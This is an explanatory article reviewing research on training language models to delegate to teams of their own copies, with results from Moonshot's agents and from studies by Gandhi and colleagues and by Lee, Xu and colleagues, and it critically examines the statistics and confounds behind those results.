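Delegation saves time only when parts of a task can run at once. Moonshot's team of agents reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as its single agent. Gandhi and colleagues also compared a team with a single agent, and on the deepest recipes that both solved, the team took more steps (694 versus 252) but less time (73 seconds versus 180). The team also processed fewer tokens, about 1.2 million compared with 8.6 million, because a single agent has to reread its growing history at every step.

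On web research questions in which each search depends on the answer to the last, only 1.6% of sub-agents ran in parallel, compared with 84% in the crafting game. On questions that both systems answered correctly, the team took 18 times as long as the single agent and used 28 times as many tokens. The team answered more questions correctly, 20 of 50 compared with 12, but the sample is small.

On an easy task, finding one relevant email in an inbox, the model trained to delegate learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when a task is hard enough to benefit from being split or too long to fit in one context window.

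### A new ability or a familiar tool

When an orchestrator's sub-agents are frozen, delegating to them is much like using any other tool. The orchestrator sends a request and gets back a result, and the sub-agent has no goals of its own to take into account. One could reasonably call this single-agent training with an unusually capable tool. Even when the sub-agents also learn, as in *WideSeek-R1*, they share the orchestrator's goal and weights.

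Before this training, Gandhi and colleagues' model could also solve some crafting tasks by delegating, with a prompt that recommended doing so. Training made the model much better at delegating, and the skill extended beyond what it had practised. The researchers allowed at most six levels of delegation in training, but the model used more for deeper recipes.

*Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the model already had the ability. In this method, a model writes instructions for a team of its own copies, runs the team, judges the work and improves the instructions. The model then learns to imitate the best transcripts, with the team instructions removed, and the cycle repeats.

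Training mostly taught Qwen3.6-27B to organise a team unprompted, which it could already do when asked. The researchers gave the model research programming tasks without mentioning a team. It delegated in 1 of 110 runs before training, compared with 48 after one cycle of training and 87 after two. When they told the untrained model to organise a team, it delegated in all 110 runs, and in 103 of them one sub-agent read code that another had written.

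That habit seems to account for much of the improvement in its work. Outside judges preferred the work of the model trained for one cycle to that of the untrained model in 62.4% of comparisons when neither received instructions about a team, and in 53.5% when both did. As with Anthropic's groups of agents, the untrained model mainly lacked the disposition to use a skill rather than the skill itself.

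Some of the gains did not come from delegation. On MLR-Bench, where a model carries out a small machine-learning project and writes a paper, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 after two cycles, although no model delegated in any of these runs. The score rose because the model finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31, while the finished papers scored no higher on average.

### What the length-matched pairs can show

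Lee and colleagues also report that judges preferred a team's work to a single agent's 85.1% of the time. Both the teams and the single agents used the untrained model, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of joint training. The teams also generated more text, averaging about 142,000 tokens per task compared with 59,000 for single agents.

To check whether length explained the preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which the team's output was between 0.8 and 1.25 times as long as the single agent's. Only 10 of 206 pairs qualified. Two judge models assessed each pair twice and preferred the team's output in 32 of the 40 judgments (80%), but these judgments are not independent because they cover only ten pairs. Even if the team had won eight of the ten pairs outright, the evidence would be weak, since a fair coin gives at least eight heads in ten tosses about 5% of the time.

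The subset suggests that length may not be the whole explanation, but it is too small to show how much advantage remains. It is also not a test with equal budgets, because the lengths only happened to match, and a single agent that wrote as much as a team may have been struggling with the task. The orchestrator also had instructions to check each piece of work and send back any that had problems, which could improve the result without any division of labour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of delegation.

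They came closer to testing what a model learns from teams by training copies of the same model on transcripts of either teams or single agents. These are the shares of judgments in which each copy's work beat the untrained model's:

| Training transcripts | Four tasks used in training | One new task |
|---|---|---|
| 17 from single agents | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| 17 from teams | 60.3% | 39.0% |
| 78 from single agents | 61.7% | 48.3% |
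| 119 from teams | 73.3% | 48.3% |

Team transcripts gave better results on the training tasks, but they also contained more text, and the largest set covered eight tasks instead of four. On the new task, the two larger sets produced identical scores, and none of the four copies did better than the untrained model.
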